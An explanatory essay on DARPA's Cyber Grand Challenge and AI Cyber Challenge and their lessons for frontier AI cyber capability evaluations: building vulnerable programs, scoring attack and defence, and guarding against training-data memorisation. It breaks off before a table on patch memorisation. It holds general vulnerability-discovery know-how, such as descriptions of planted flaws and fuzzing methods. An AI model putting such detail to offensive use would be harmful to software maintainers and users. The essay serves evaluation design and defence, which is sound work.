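# What DARPA's autonomous cyber challenges teach about designing frontier capability evaluations

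## The two competitions and what a frontier cyber evaluation is for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, has run two contests in which computer systems had to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) ran from 2014 to 2016 and used programs that the organisers had commissioned for the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025, after large language models had arrived, and used real open-source projects. Both times DARPA had to decide what counts as a flaw and what counts as a fix, and then find a way to check machine-made answers in bulk. Anyone who tests leading AI models for hacking ability faces the same problems. Such a test is a frontier capability evaluation, which measures what a leading model can do so that people can judge its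 risk or usefulness, rather than to award a prize.

### Flaws, proofs and repairs

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend. Many serious vulnerabilities occur in programs written in C and C++, where a program can write past the end of the memory it has set aside and overwrite whatever is next to it. An exploit is an input or small program that uses a vulnerability to do what an attacker wants, such as run commands on the victim's server. A patch is a change to the code that removes the mistake without breaking the rest of the program. Vulnerabilities can go unpatched for years. The Heartbleed flaw was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before a fix was distributed in spring 2014, and by then, according to DARPA (2016), it had exposed about half a million secure servers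 to theft.

Much of the automated search for vulnerabilities relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on a large number of automatically generated inputs and watching for errors. A fuzzer works through a harness, a small program that feeds the inputs into one part of a larger project, such as the routine that reads an image file. Because a program can corrupt its own memory and keep running, developers also build in a sanitizer, a tool that stops the run and reports an error when the program breaks a rule about memory or some other kind of safety.

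With these tools in place, a machine can check a claim that a program has a flaw. The claimant submits an input, and the referee runs the program on it to see whether it misbehaves. An input or interaction that triggers the flaw is a proof of vulnerability (PoV). A crash is enough to show that the flaw is real, but an attacker usually wants more, so a PoV can fall well short of an exploit.

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a competitor's complete autonomous entry, including any AI models, the analysis tools and the code that coordinates them. *House Rules*, a paper by the organisers (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), explains that each CRS in CGC received a compiled program known to be vulnerable. It had to return a replacement without the flaw and a PoV against the original.

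### The Cyber Grand Challenge

CGC took place on DECREE, an operating system that existed only for this purpose, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page. Of the 104 teams that registered, 28 reached the qualifying event in June 2015, where their machines had 24 hours to work through 131 programs. Human contests of the same type usually set about ten programs over 48 hours, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*. Seven teams qualified, and each received $750,000 to prepare for the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. There the seven systems played capture the flag, in which every player defends a server running the same unfamiliar software and attacks everyone else's. The game lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* records 82 programs entering and leaving play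 on a fixed schedule. A system could patch its own copies, fire PoVs at its rivals, and inspect a rival's patch one round before it went live. The machines stood on a stage with no network link to the outside, so a robot transferred the data across the gap by changing Blu-ray discs.

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Xandra, from the team TECHx, won $1 million, and Mechanical Phish, from the university-based team Shellphish, won $750,000. The scores were close. Communications of the ACM reports 270,042 points for Mayhem and 262,036 for Xandra, with a gap of under 11% between first and last.

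In the qualifier, the teams together fixed all 590 flaws that the organisers knew of. In the final, Price and colleagues report that competitors proved a vulnerability in only 20 of the 82 programs. These figures are compatible because the first pools the repairs of 28 teams, while the second counts successful attacks on software that rivals were free to patch. Neither figure measures how good any one system was.

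### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran AIxCC with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, and with help from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account and reports 42 teams in the semifinal of August 2024; DARPA (2024) spoke of "nearly 40" systems. For the semifinal, the organisers planted flaws, known as synthetic vulnerabilities, in five well-known projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. The seven best teams each received $2 million and a year to improve their systems. In the scored round of the final, which opened in June 2025, those seven systems ran by themselves for around 143 hours on 53 challenges drawn from real C and Java projects. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for calls to commercial language models. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung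 Research and two South Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million. The security firm Trail of Bits won the second prize of $3 million, and Theori, a US and South Korean team, won the third of $1.5 million.

Some challenges were full scans, in which a system searched a whole code base, and others were delta scans, in which it looked only for flaws that a given code change introduced or exposed. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) lists three ways to earn points: find an input that crashes the program or sets off a sanitizer, fix the root cause without breaking the program's tests, or judge whether a code-checking tool's warning, given in the standard SARIF format, is right. A system could also earn or lose points by stating which of its findings belonged together.

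The largest changes from CGC to AIxCC were that systems no longer attacked each other and that they worked on source code instead of compiled programs. DARPA wanted tools that open-source maintainers could use, and modelled the contest on their daily work.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA first announced 70 synthetic vulnerabilities and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the discovery rate from 77% to 86% without any change in the number found. The systems patched 68% of all 63 vulnerabilities and about 80% of the 54 they found, but the announcement wrongly describes the 68% as the share of *identified* vulnerabilities patched.

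DARPA compared these figures with those from the semifinal, where systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The systems had improved, but the test had also changed. The projects were largely different, and the organisers had dropped the semifinal's rule that a patch counted only if the same system had also produced a PoV for the flaw.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, including zero-days, which are flaws the software's maintainers do not yet know about. DARPA counted 18 zero-days in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with at least one from every team.

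Much of what is public about AIxCC comes from that one study, so it matters that participants in the contest wrote it, led by the winner's side. The version that Zhang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 has 21 authors. Eight of them, including the first and the last, list Georgia Tech, which led the winning team, as their affiliation. Others come from Texas A&M University and the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, which built rival finalists, and six work for Kudu Dynamics, one of the contest's organisers.

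That gave the authors access no outsider had to the full competition database and all seven teams. The teams reviewed the passages about themselves before submission, and the paper includes the winner's failures, such as Team Atlanta's system being unavailable for every Java challenge in one project. Counts taken from the database are therefore fairly reliable. The authors' explanations of why Team Atlanta won and their assessments of how hard a challenge was call for more caution. To estimate difficulty, they ran a fuzzer and a patching agent on the challenges, and both tools come from Team Atlanta's own software. They also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which provides an outside check on the patching half of that comparison.

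### Ranking systems and measuring what a model can do

DARPA did not set out to measure AI capability in either contest. Its early programme page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, said the first machines would be no match for expert analysts and offered them "a league of their own". In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the programme, described its primary goal as a proof of principle that machine-speed defence is possible. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists six objectives for AIxCC, none of which is to find out how capable the models are. They include seeding new software companies, drawing bright people into the field and getting AI-driven security tools adopted.

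This is acceptable in a contest, where prize money and scoring rules exist to pull research in a chosen direction and the organisers need a ranking that the losers will accept. Whoever runs a frontier capability evaluation needs an estimate of what a model could do in the hands of someone who uses it well. The estimate is often used to decide whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, a level of ability at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards or a delay. An estimate that is too low can put a dangerous model on the market with weak protection, which is much worse than the unneeded precautions that follow from one that is too high. A success in such a test is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the model did not manage the task in that attempt, with the tools, time and money it had.

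The AIxCC final illustrates the difference. The systems of Trail of Bits and Theori kept pace early on, but the telemetry that Zhang and colleagues examined shows no activity from Trail of Bits after the third of the seven phases, or from Theori after the fourth. The university-led team 42-b3yond-6ug came second in points for finding flaws, with 70.1 to Team Atlanta's 79.6, but scored only 14.2 for patches, against 171 for Team Atlanta, the winner, because of a bug in the code that submitted them. These are fair contest results, since DARPA wanted systems that run unattended and a system that stops working has failed at that task. But the 14.2 is nearly useless as a measure of how well the underlying models can repair code.

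A contest score also measures the whole CRS, and the model may be a small part of it. 42-b3yond-6ug searched for flaws mainly with conventional fuzzing and used language models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. Trail of Bits chose not to use the most powerful reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be enough if engineers had broken the problem down well. It still came second, which suggests its engineering was good but doesn't show what the strongest models of 2025 could have done.

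A ranking also doesn't show how good any of the competitors were in absolute terms. Days after winning CGC, Mayhem entered the human capture-the-flag tournament at the DEF CON hacker convention and finished last of 15, as Walker had predicted. Someone who wanted to know in August 2016 whether machines could threaten expert-defended systems would have learned more from that result than from the CGC win.

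A contest is better, though, at showing how much a technology can do. Seven expert teams with millions of dollars at stake spent a year or more getting all they could out of their systems, each in a different way. An evaluator who tries one model with one scaffold (the tools, prompts and control code that turn a model into an agent) is more likely to miss an ability that is there. For the same reason, pooled results such as the 54 of 63 are nearer to the limit of what the technology could do than any single team's score, although they describe seven systems running side by side, not an actual product.

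### Attack and defence as separate questions

An evaluator has to assess separately how much a model would help an attacker and how much it would help a defender. Both contests combined the two into a single total. CGC multiplied a score for finding flaws in rivals' software by scores for keeping one's own software safe and working, while AIxCC gave a patch three times the weight of a discovery (DARPA, 2025). Such scoring suits a contest meant to produce defensive tools, but in a risk evaluation it hides how much a model would help an attacker, since a model that finds every flaw and repairs none could end up with a modest total.

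These abilities do not always go together in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe seven planted flaws in Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, that several systems detected but none patched. In the networking tool shadowsocks, three systems fixed flaws for which they had no PoV. The organisers had repeated one mistake in five places in a single large function, so a system that recognised the pattern could correct every copy. Discovery helps both defenders and attackers, because a PoV shows a maintainer that there is something to repair and gives an attacker a place to start. AIxCC tested attacking ability only as far as causing a crash, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a system could take over a machine.

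Builders of cyber contests and evaluations make their decisions in roughly the same order. They first write or choose the vulnerable programs and try to ensure that models trained on public code haven't memorised the answers. They then decide what a machine will accept as proof of a flaw, and how to tell a good repair from one that merely stops the crash. Finally, they work out how to score attack and defence and how to run the event without human intervention. DARPA's two contests differed at the first step. Its contractors wrote 250 small programs from scratch for CGC, while the AIxCC organisers planted most of their flaws in software that people already use.

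## Building the vulnerable programs

Organisers can get flawed software for a test in three ways. They can write new programs with flaws in them, plant flaws in real projects, or leave real software as it is and count the flaws a system finds.

Writing new programs gives the organisers the most control. They know where the flaws are, and can decide how hard each one should be and what the program ought to do. But the programs are smaller and tidier than most software that people use, so a system that does well on them may do badly elsewhere. Planting flaws in a real project keeps the real code, with its size and awkward build process, and the organisers still know where the planted flaws are. But those flaws are artificial and can look out of place to anyone who knows the project. Naturally occurring flaws avoid that problem, but nobody knows how many there are. If a system finds six in a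 large project, it may have found nearly all of them or hardly any, so an evaluator cannot calculate a success rate.

Although AIxCC relied mainly on planted flaws, it also gave points for natural ones.

### What a CGC author delivered

Each CGC program was a network service, such as one for transferring files, that used a protocol its author had invented. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, authors wrote in C or C++ and included at least one memory corruption flaw that an outsider could trigger over the network. They submitted the source code, the compiled program and a description that classified each planted flaw under the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weakness types.

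The author also had to supply a PoV for each planted flaw, called the reference PoV, to show that the flaw was real. Without one, a test may contain a flaw that no input can reach, and every competitor then fails an impossible task.

Authors also had to supply a generator of functional tests, which check that a repaired program still does its job. Price and colleagues explain that these were needed because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. The generator could produce thousands of tests, each with an input and the logic for judging the program's reply, and together they served as a specification a machine could check. Most of the tests came from a tool that walked through a graph of the service's possible states. For a file server, one path might be to log in, upload a file, rename it and download it again. In the final, the referee ran up to 1,050 tests on a program in each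 round and mixed competitors' PoVs in with them, so a defending system had to tell attacks from ordinary use.

In guidance that MIT Lincoln Laboratory reproduces, DARPA warned challenge authors that competitors make no progress if programs are too hard, and that there is nothing to measure if they are too easy. It asked for programs ranging from challenging to beyond the state of the art, so authors had to know what the best automated tools of the day could do. For the final, authors also stated the intended difficulty of finding, proving and repairing the flaw in each challenge. Rating these separately makes sense because a flaw can be easy to see in the code but very hard to trigger, as some of the AIxCC flaws later showed.

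Writing the programs from scratch had two other advantages. The programs had so little in common that studying one gave a competitor no help with the next. And because nobody used them, the organisers could publish every program, flaw and attack without putting anyone at risk.

### Why the operating system had only seven system calls

Programs use system calls to request services from the operating system, such as opening a file or sending data. Linux has several hundred system calls, while DECREE, the operating system for CGC, had seven. According to Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?*, DECREE also had no threads, shared memory or signals.

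The main benefit was repeatability. *What is DECREE?*, by LegitBS, the group that ran the human capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, compares a CGC program to a pure mathematical function. Given the same starting conditions and input, it produces the same output every time, through the same sequence of instructions and memory accesses. On an ordinary computer, a crash can depend on which of two threads runs first or on a file's current contents, so a referee may be unable to reproduce a valid PoV. DECREE programs could not open files and could communicate only through channels that the evaluation tools had opened for them.

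A small set of system calls also makes analysis tools easier to write, since a tool that simulates a program has to model every call the program can make. This helped researchers whose methods were not yet ready for full-sized software, but it also removed much of what makes such software hard to analyse.

### The case for and against the CGC programs as a benchmark

Shortly before the 2016 final, Trail of Bits argued that the programs might be the most useful result of CGC. Researchers had no common way to compare bug-finding tools, and the company pointed to machine learning, which had advanced quickly once it had standard benchmarks. Earlier test collections were mostly snippets of faulty code. The CGC programs included games, content management systems and image processors, so a tool had to find a few flaws in a lot of sound code. They also came with triggers for the flaws, patches and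 functional tests, so researchers could use them to evaluate repairs as well as discovery.

The company's boldest claim was that all the bugs in the programs were very probably known, unlike those in an open-source project with a few bugs added. If so, the bugs a tool missed would be as informative as those it found, and any other report would be a false alarm. But this is a judgement about how thoroughly people had looked, and nobody can prove it. Price and colleagues note that no technique can list every exploitable flaw in a program, so they measured security partly by the attacks competitors devised. The claim is more plausible for a small program with few ways to interact with its surroundings than for a web browser.

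The main weakness, according to Trail of Bits, was that competitors had spent years adapting their tools to the peculiarities of DECREE, which nobody uses for real work. The company therefore ported the programs to Windows, Mac OS X and Linux, replacing each of the seven system calls with its nearest equivalent. This let researchers test ordinary tools on them, but the programs had still been written to be exploited.

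Team Atlanta's later experience in AIxCC suggests how much this simplicity had mattered. The team had hoped to save time by using existing analysis tools, but found that even leading ones such as SymCC, which works out what input would steer a program down a chosen path, needed a lot of engineering before they could handle large real projects.

### From the semifinal to OSS-Fuzz

When DARPA published the first details of AIxCC, Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* called the contest a major step beyond CGC in realism, because the challenges came from real software and included the source code. Under the early plans, at least half of the challenges would be in C or C++, and the rest could be in any of eight other languages, from Java to PHP. lkmidas (2025), a contestant, also recalls that the organisers' early plans for the variety of projects were very ambitious. By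 the final, however, only flaws in C and Java counted.

For their first sample challenge, the organisers put a flaw that had become public in 2021 back into the Linux kernel. Reusing an old flaw is attractive because real developers made the mistake and the correct repair already exists. But a language model's training data may include a description of the flaw, so for the final the organisers mostly wrote new flaws that resembled historical ones.

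Besides the Linux kernel and SQLite, the AIxCC semifinal used the web server Nginx, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, a library that extracts text from documents. The organisers planted 59 flaws in the five projects. The systems found 22 of them and patched 15. DARPA also reports that one system found a bug in SQLite that nobody had planted.

Zhang and colleagues report that preparing each semifinal project separately took a great deal of engineering. For the final, the organisers therefore used projects already set up for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. These projects come with build instructions and harnesses in a common format, so the organisers could handle many more of them, and each competitor could write one set of code to build and run them all. When the organisers wanted a project that OSS-Fuzz didn't cover, they added it.

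This choice also determined what the contest could measure. DARPA defined a vulnerability as something that enables a crash reachable through a harness, so a flaw in code that no harness exercised earned no points. The common format wasn't fully uniform. One challenge based on the image library libavif used a different fuzzing framework, and those based on PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, included their own copy of a fuzzer, which overrode the competitor's. Each of these differences broke some competitors' systems. DARPA wanted tools that work on software as it is, whereas an organiser measuring only skill at finding flaws would have removed such obstacles.

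### What the final contained

The final had 48 scored challenges from 24 repositories (14 in C and 10 in Java). In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney, DARPA's programme manager for AIxCC, counted 53 challenges and 28 repositories. His count includes five unscored challenges that had no harness, four of which came from repositories with no scored challenges. The smallest scored project, the photo-metadata library libexif, has about 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million.

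Across these challenges, Zhang and colleagues count 63 flaws of 34 types, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers planted all but a few, which were zero-days they came across while building the challenges. The flaws included memory errors, command injection (where an outsider gets the program to run a command of their choosing) and path traversal (where a crafted file name makes the program reach files outside the folder it should stay in).

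Sixteen of the challenges were full scans and contained 33 of the flaws. The other 32 were delta scans and contained 30. In a delta scan, the faulty code didn't have to be in the change itself. DARPA gives the example of old faulty code that no input could reach until a configuration change switched it on. This counted because the crash became possible only after the change.

Some challenges had no planted flaw and were used only to look for natural ones. Zhang and colleagues count eight of these, but their detailed listing shows twelve (seven full scans and five delta scans). In the same listing, the code changes with a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. This is a weakness in the design, because a system given this information could have used length alone to tell whether a change contained a planted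 flaw.

### How hard the planted flaws were

Zhang and colleagues estimated difficulty by running a conventional fuzzer, with no language model, on every harness that led to a planted flaw. Each run used 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, and they combined the results of three runs. The table compares the fuzzer's findings with those of the seven competing systems.

| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
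|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| The fuzzer found | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the competing systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

So a technique that predates language models could find more than half of the flaws, and three quarters of those in C. According to their notes, the organisers deliberately made most of the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks and the Linux component systemd easy to find, because they meant them to test patching and the sorting of duplicate findings. Those three projects account for 21 of the 40 C flaws. The fuzzer also had an easier task than the competitors, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses they knew to be worth the effort. However, a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more than 34 flaws.

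The Java flaws were harder for the fuzzer to find because Java programs often require highly structured input, such as a valid XML document, which random changes rarely produce. Several flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The language models made a clear difference because they could read the source code, work out the required format and write a matching input. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed.

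Of the 22 flaws that only the competing systems found, 15 were in delta scans, where the code change indicated roughly where to look. Delta scans are realistic, since maintainers review proposed changes and attackers study newly published ones. But they are much easier than searching a whole code base, and reporting a single discovery rate for both tasks hides that difference.

### How realistic they were

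*AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), written by curl's maintainer, describes the flaws that the organisers planted in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In three places they invented a new network protocol, one with the misspelt name "totallyfineprotocl", and put a null pointer error (an attempt to use a memory address that points nowhere) into the code that handled it. Elsewhere they added code that copied a web server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking its length. Another flaw was an array indexed by the current second, which went wrong in a minute with a leap second. The maintainer found the flaws "rather straight forward" and not deeply hidden, and suspected that many current tools could find them, but had hardly looked at the other projects and allowed that those might be harder.

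The contest results complicate this verdict. Two of the three null pointer errors that looked crude to the maintainer are among the seven flaws that neither the fuzzer nor any competitor found. According to Zhang and colleagues, an input could reach one of them only after a series of bit-level transformations, and the other only after AES encryption and a further encoding step. Language models made small mistakes in working through these steps and produced the wrong input. The maintainer judged how easy the errors were to spot, whereas competitors had to produce an input that triggered them. The organisers had made these obvious errors hard to trigger by putting a puzzle in front of them. Real flaws can also lie behind encryption, but there the encryption is part of a working protocol that other code and documentation help to explain.

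Some of the flaws were more obviously artificial. Zhang and colleagues describe at least three as backdoors in the style of a hacking contest, labelled with the word "flag", which players of such contests look for. A system could repair one just by deleting it. No attacker would label a backdoor this way, and a model that has read many write-ups of hacking contests may recognise the label without understanding the code around it.

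Some of the flaws also repeated one another. The three invented protocols in curl contained much the same error, and the five flaws in shadowsocks were copies of one mistake. A system that could handle one could probably handle the others, so the 63 flaws amount to fewer than 63 independent tests, and a discovery rate based on them is less precise than the count suggests. Nearly half of the flaws, 28, came from three projects: Wireshark, PDFBox and Apache POI.

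Planting flaws in real software preserved an important difficulty, because real projects are full of things that look like flaws. curl's maintainer mentions that an AI tool had recently reported over 600 potential issues in curl, some of them correct and some not, and suspects that such noise was the competitors' real obstacle. A small program written for a test contains far less code that could mislead a tool.

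### The flaws that nobody planted

The zero-days are the best evidence that the systems could do more than recognise flaws the organisers had planted, but the sources disagree about how many there were. DARPA reported 18 (six in C and 12 in Java), while Zhang and colleagues list 25 (10 in C and 15 in Java) across ten projects. Neither source explains the difference. DARPA's figure was early, and when Carney presented it he said more information would follow once the organisers had finished reporting the flaws to the maintainers. The total also depends on whether similar crashes are counted separately. The later list has three integer overflows in shadowsocks and several entries for PDFBox running out of memory or stack space.

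A third count comes from the security firm Ada Logics, which checked the findings before anything went to the maintainers. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the firm reproduced all 27 candidates. By then, developers had already fixed some, and OSS-Fuzz had found another. Others didn't count as security problems because they fell outside what the affected project promises to protect against. Apache POI, for instance, tells users to expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so a file that causes one isn't a vulnerability by the project's standard.

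This affects how reliable the higher totals are. Thirteen of the 15 Java zero-days that Zhang and colleagues list are in PDFBox and POI, but neither is among the six affected projects that Woeste names. The number of natural flaws that a maintainer would treat as a security problem may therefore be well below 25. An automated referee can confirm that a program crashes, but someone who knows the project has to decide whether the crash matters, which makes natural flaws laborious to grade.

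The teams' results since the contest are more persuasive. Woeste reports that the team behind FuzzingBrain, one of the finalist systems, later found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 elsewhere. These figures show that teams whose systems did well on planted flaws could also find real ones in large numbers. They can't show how well a score on planted flaws predicts success on real ones, because the teams kept improving their systems after the final and nobody knows how many flaws they missed.

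### Choosing tasks for a frontier model

Planted flaws let an evaluator calculate what fraction of them a model found, but the answer key for real software is never complete, because the software also contains natural flaws. DARPA's organisers dealt with this by working out what each challenge contained from their own PoVs and patches together with the results of the round, rather than fixing the list of vulnerabilities in advance. An evaluator who treats every finding outside the answer key as a false alarm will penalise a model for finding real flaws, and will do so more often as models improve.

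The AIxCC flaws were well matched in difficulty to the systems of 2025 but leave little room to measure stronger ones. The seven teams together missed only nine flaws, and the fuzzer could find two of those. A new model that found all but the remaining seven would score only slightly above the pooled result of 2025, however much more capable it was. A test in this state is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish them or show their limits. The hardest tasks also measure rather specific things. Apart from the two in curl, the flaws that nobody found are in Java. Zhang and colleagues describe one Java harness, for PDFBox, with six flaws that all cause hangs or exhaust the memory. Once a fuzzer hits the shallowest of these, it keeps hitting it and never reaches the others, so a model that missed them might have failed because of its tools.

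Easy tasks are still worth including because they show whether the set-up works. When competitors in the final missed flaws that the fuzzer could find, Zhang and colleagues traced the failures to problems such as a missing sanitizer or a build that filled the disk, rather than an inability to find the flaw. If a frontier model fails on a flaw that a fuzzer can find in six hours, the evaluator should check the set-up before concluding anything about the model.

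Difficult, realistic flaws are the hardest part to supply because people have to make them by hand. Whoever creates one must understand the project well enough to hide a mistake in it, make sure that some input can trigger it, and write a correct repair to compare others against. DARPA put competitors' average cost per task at about $152, but its announcement does not include the cost of creating a task. Curl's maintainer, who wanted harder flaws in future contests, conceded on daniel.haxx.se that they would mean more work for the organisers.

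Letting other people reuse the tasks gets more use out of the work of building them. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* offers the challenges for download, a viewer that shows how systems detect the vulnerabilities in each code base, and a benchmark for comparing language models. Anyone can run a model on flaws that took the organisers months to prepare, but because the flaws are on the open internet, developers may also collect them as training data for later models.

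## Keeping answers out of the model's memory

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which for models that write code includes a large share of the world's public source code. If a passage occurs many times in the collection, the model may be able to reproduce it almost word for word. Fixes for security flaws in popular open-source projects occur many times because the developers publish the repaired code, other projects copy it, and bug reports and security advisories explain what was wrong. If an evaluator asks a model to repair the version from before the fix, the model may recall the published repair instead of working one out, which is called memorisation.

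Memory can help a model even more in finding a flaw than in repairing one. For a repair, the model usually gets a sanitizer report that shows where the program crashed, but to find a flaw it may have to search millions of lines of code. If it remembers which function was once vulnerable, it can skip most of that search.

Memorisation makes scores too high. In testing whether a model is dangerous, overestimating its ability is less harmful than underestimating it, but high scores can also lead maintainers to trust a model with repairs it can't make on new code. Memorisation also makes comparisons over time unreliable, since a newer model may beat an older one only because its training data contained more of the answers.

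The CGC organisers faced a weaker form of this problem. No competitor in 2016 had a model trained on the internet, but a team could still have tuned its tools to known programs or stored a list of their flaws. The organisers prevented this by using only new programs. Those programs are now public, along with their flaws and attacks, so a current model may well have been trained on them, and a good score on them means less than it did in 2016.

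AIxCC used real software, which meant projects that the large language models had almost certainly read. The organisers could keep only the flaws new.

### What AIxCC blocked by design

The organizers' main protection was to write most of the flaws themselves. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, Carney said the planted flaws had "never been seen by any person or LLM before". A model can't recall an unpublished repair or find it through a web search. Most of the flaws resembled historical ones, so a model could still use what it had learned about the mistakes programmers tend to make. This is fair because human experts rely on the same knowledge.

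DARPA also kept the projects secret until the round opened, when it cut every team off from its own system. Otherwise a team could have spent months studying Wireshark and writing special rules for it. This secrecy limits what engineers can prepare, but it doesn't affect what a commercial model has already learned about Wireshark in training.

During the round, a system could reach only the competition's own interface, the approved commercial language models, and whatever it needed to build and run the challenges. This stopped it from looking up a project's known flaws or downloading the public version of the code. The organisers couldn't close the network completely because some challenges, such as those based on PDFBox, download some of their dependencies during the build.

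A model can also find answers in a project's version history, which records every past change and usually the developers' reasons for it. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*, the semifinal challenges came with histories of fewer than 100 changes. A short history contains fewer old fixes to copy, whether or not the organisers intended that.

### What depended on rules and audits

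In the semifinal, teams could use only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the final, DARPA let them train their own, which meant a team could train a model on every known flaw in the projects it expected to see. DARPA therefore required teams to get each custom model approved at least seven days before the round and to publish its design and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Teams also had to give the organisers the training data and everything else needed to rebuild the model, so the organisers could search the data if they suspected it contained a list of known flaws.

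In practice, this rule covered very little. Zhang and colleagues found that only one team, Team Atlanta, deployed a model it had trained further, and it used that model only to pick out relevant code for its patching agents. The teams relied mostly on commercial models, whose developers don't publish their training data.

DARPA also banned models that work like a lookup table. Such a system would identify the project, retrieve a list of associated flaws, and submit guesses until something scored. In April 2025, Trail of Bits described the ban more broadly, as covering any training of custom models to memorise historical flaws in open-source software. The official rules of June 2025 are narrower. In them, DARPA calls the lookup approach "against the spirit of the competition" but doesn't specify how much stored knowledge is too much. The broad version would have been very hard to apply, because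 any model with knowledge of software security has learned much of it from historical flaws.

DARPA also banned comparing the challenge code with the public original. If a team kept a copy of the public Wireshark, its system could compare that with the challenge version and search only the differences, which would include everything the organisers had added. Looking for signs of who had written a piece of code, such as a style that didn't match the project's, was prohibited too. DARPA warned that either practice would probably lead to disqualification. The network limits stopped a system from downloading the original during the round, but a team could have packed a copy into its system beforehand, and only an inspection could catch that.

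For such inspections, DARPA planned to place sensors in the competition's infrastructure, and it required systems to log their prompts to language models and the responses. The logs had gaps because, according to Zhang and colleagues, teams uploaded them selectively to save computing effort. The requirement that teams publish their systems to receive their prize money may have been a stronger deterrent, since rivals could then search the code for a stored copy of the originals or a table of known flaws.

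### What the measures left open

No audit can remove what a model has already learned about a project. Comparing the public curl with the challenge version file by file breaks the rules, but a language model trained on many copies of curl can make roughly the same comparison from memory. It can identify the protocols the organisers invented as ones that were never part of curl, even without a stored copy. It is hard to say how much this helped, because the competing systems combined so many techniques that Zhang and colleagues could rarely trace a success to any one of them.

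The organisers reduced the overlap somewhat by using recent code. In the listing by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all the challenges start from versions dated between late 2024 and June 2025, too late for some models of the time to have trained on them. But most of the code in a new version of an old project is old. Among the exceptions, the two libexif challenges used code from 2021 and 2022, and the one for the logging library Log4j used code from July 2013. The flaw in the Log4j challenge let an outsider's text run as an instruction. Security databases put Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw that caused worldwide alarm in December 2021, in the same category, so a model's memory of it could have helped a good deal.

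Five of the seven teams brought collections of test inputs, which the rules allowed. They had gathered the files before the contest from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub. For each challenge, their systems picked inputs that suited each harness, based on its name, the file format it seemed to expect, or how much of the code each input exercised. A fuzzer that starts from valid PDF files reaches code deep inside a PDF reader much sooner than one that starts from random bytes. Using such a collection is sensible when defending real software, but in an evaluation of a model it adds knowledge that didn't come from the model, so a good result may owe more to the collection than to any reasoning.

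Carney's statement that no model had seen the flaws can also be relied on only for models whose training data ends before mid-2025. The challenges are now public, and Zhang and colleagues describe many of the flaws one by one.

### How often agents reproduce the developers' fix

Most evaluators use public benchmarks of flaws that developers have already fixed, rather than writing their own flaws, so it matters how much recall affects scores on these benchmarks. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents were just repeating the developers' fixes on SEC-bench, a public set of 300 repair tasks from real C and C++ projects. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in the company's coding agent Codex, passed 97.3% of those tasks.

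A plain text comparison is a poor way to find out, because two patches can make the same repair and still look rather different as text. In a task from the image library OpenEXR, for example, Codex added the same boundary check in the same place as the developers had, but it also worded the error message differently, wrote a comment and changed the limit of a loop.

The researchers' own measure, DiffBLEU, therefore removes comments, ignores the wording of messages and keeps added lines separate from deleted ones. The changed lines make up 60% of the score, based on how many short sequences of code the two patches share, counted once with all words equal and once with programming keywords weighted more heavily. The surrounding code makes up the other 40%, based on how much of the grammatical structure matches and whether data flow between variables in the same way.

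Shen and colleagues called a patch memorised if it scored above 0.75 out of 1. To set that threshold, three security researchers compared 100 machine-written patches with the developers' fixes and voted on which were substantially similar. In a second sample of 100, they judged every patch above the threshold to be similar, and only 1.1% of the rest.

The table shows the share of patches above the threshold. In the first column, the model worked alone, with only the faulty piece of code and a little context. In the other columns, it worked as an agent, with the whole project, a sanitizer report, a PoV and a way to test its patch. The last column is for PatchBench, the researchers' own benchmark.

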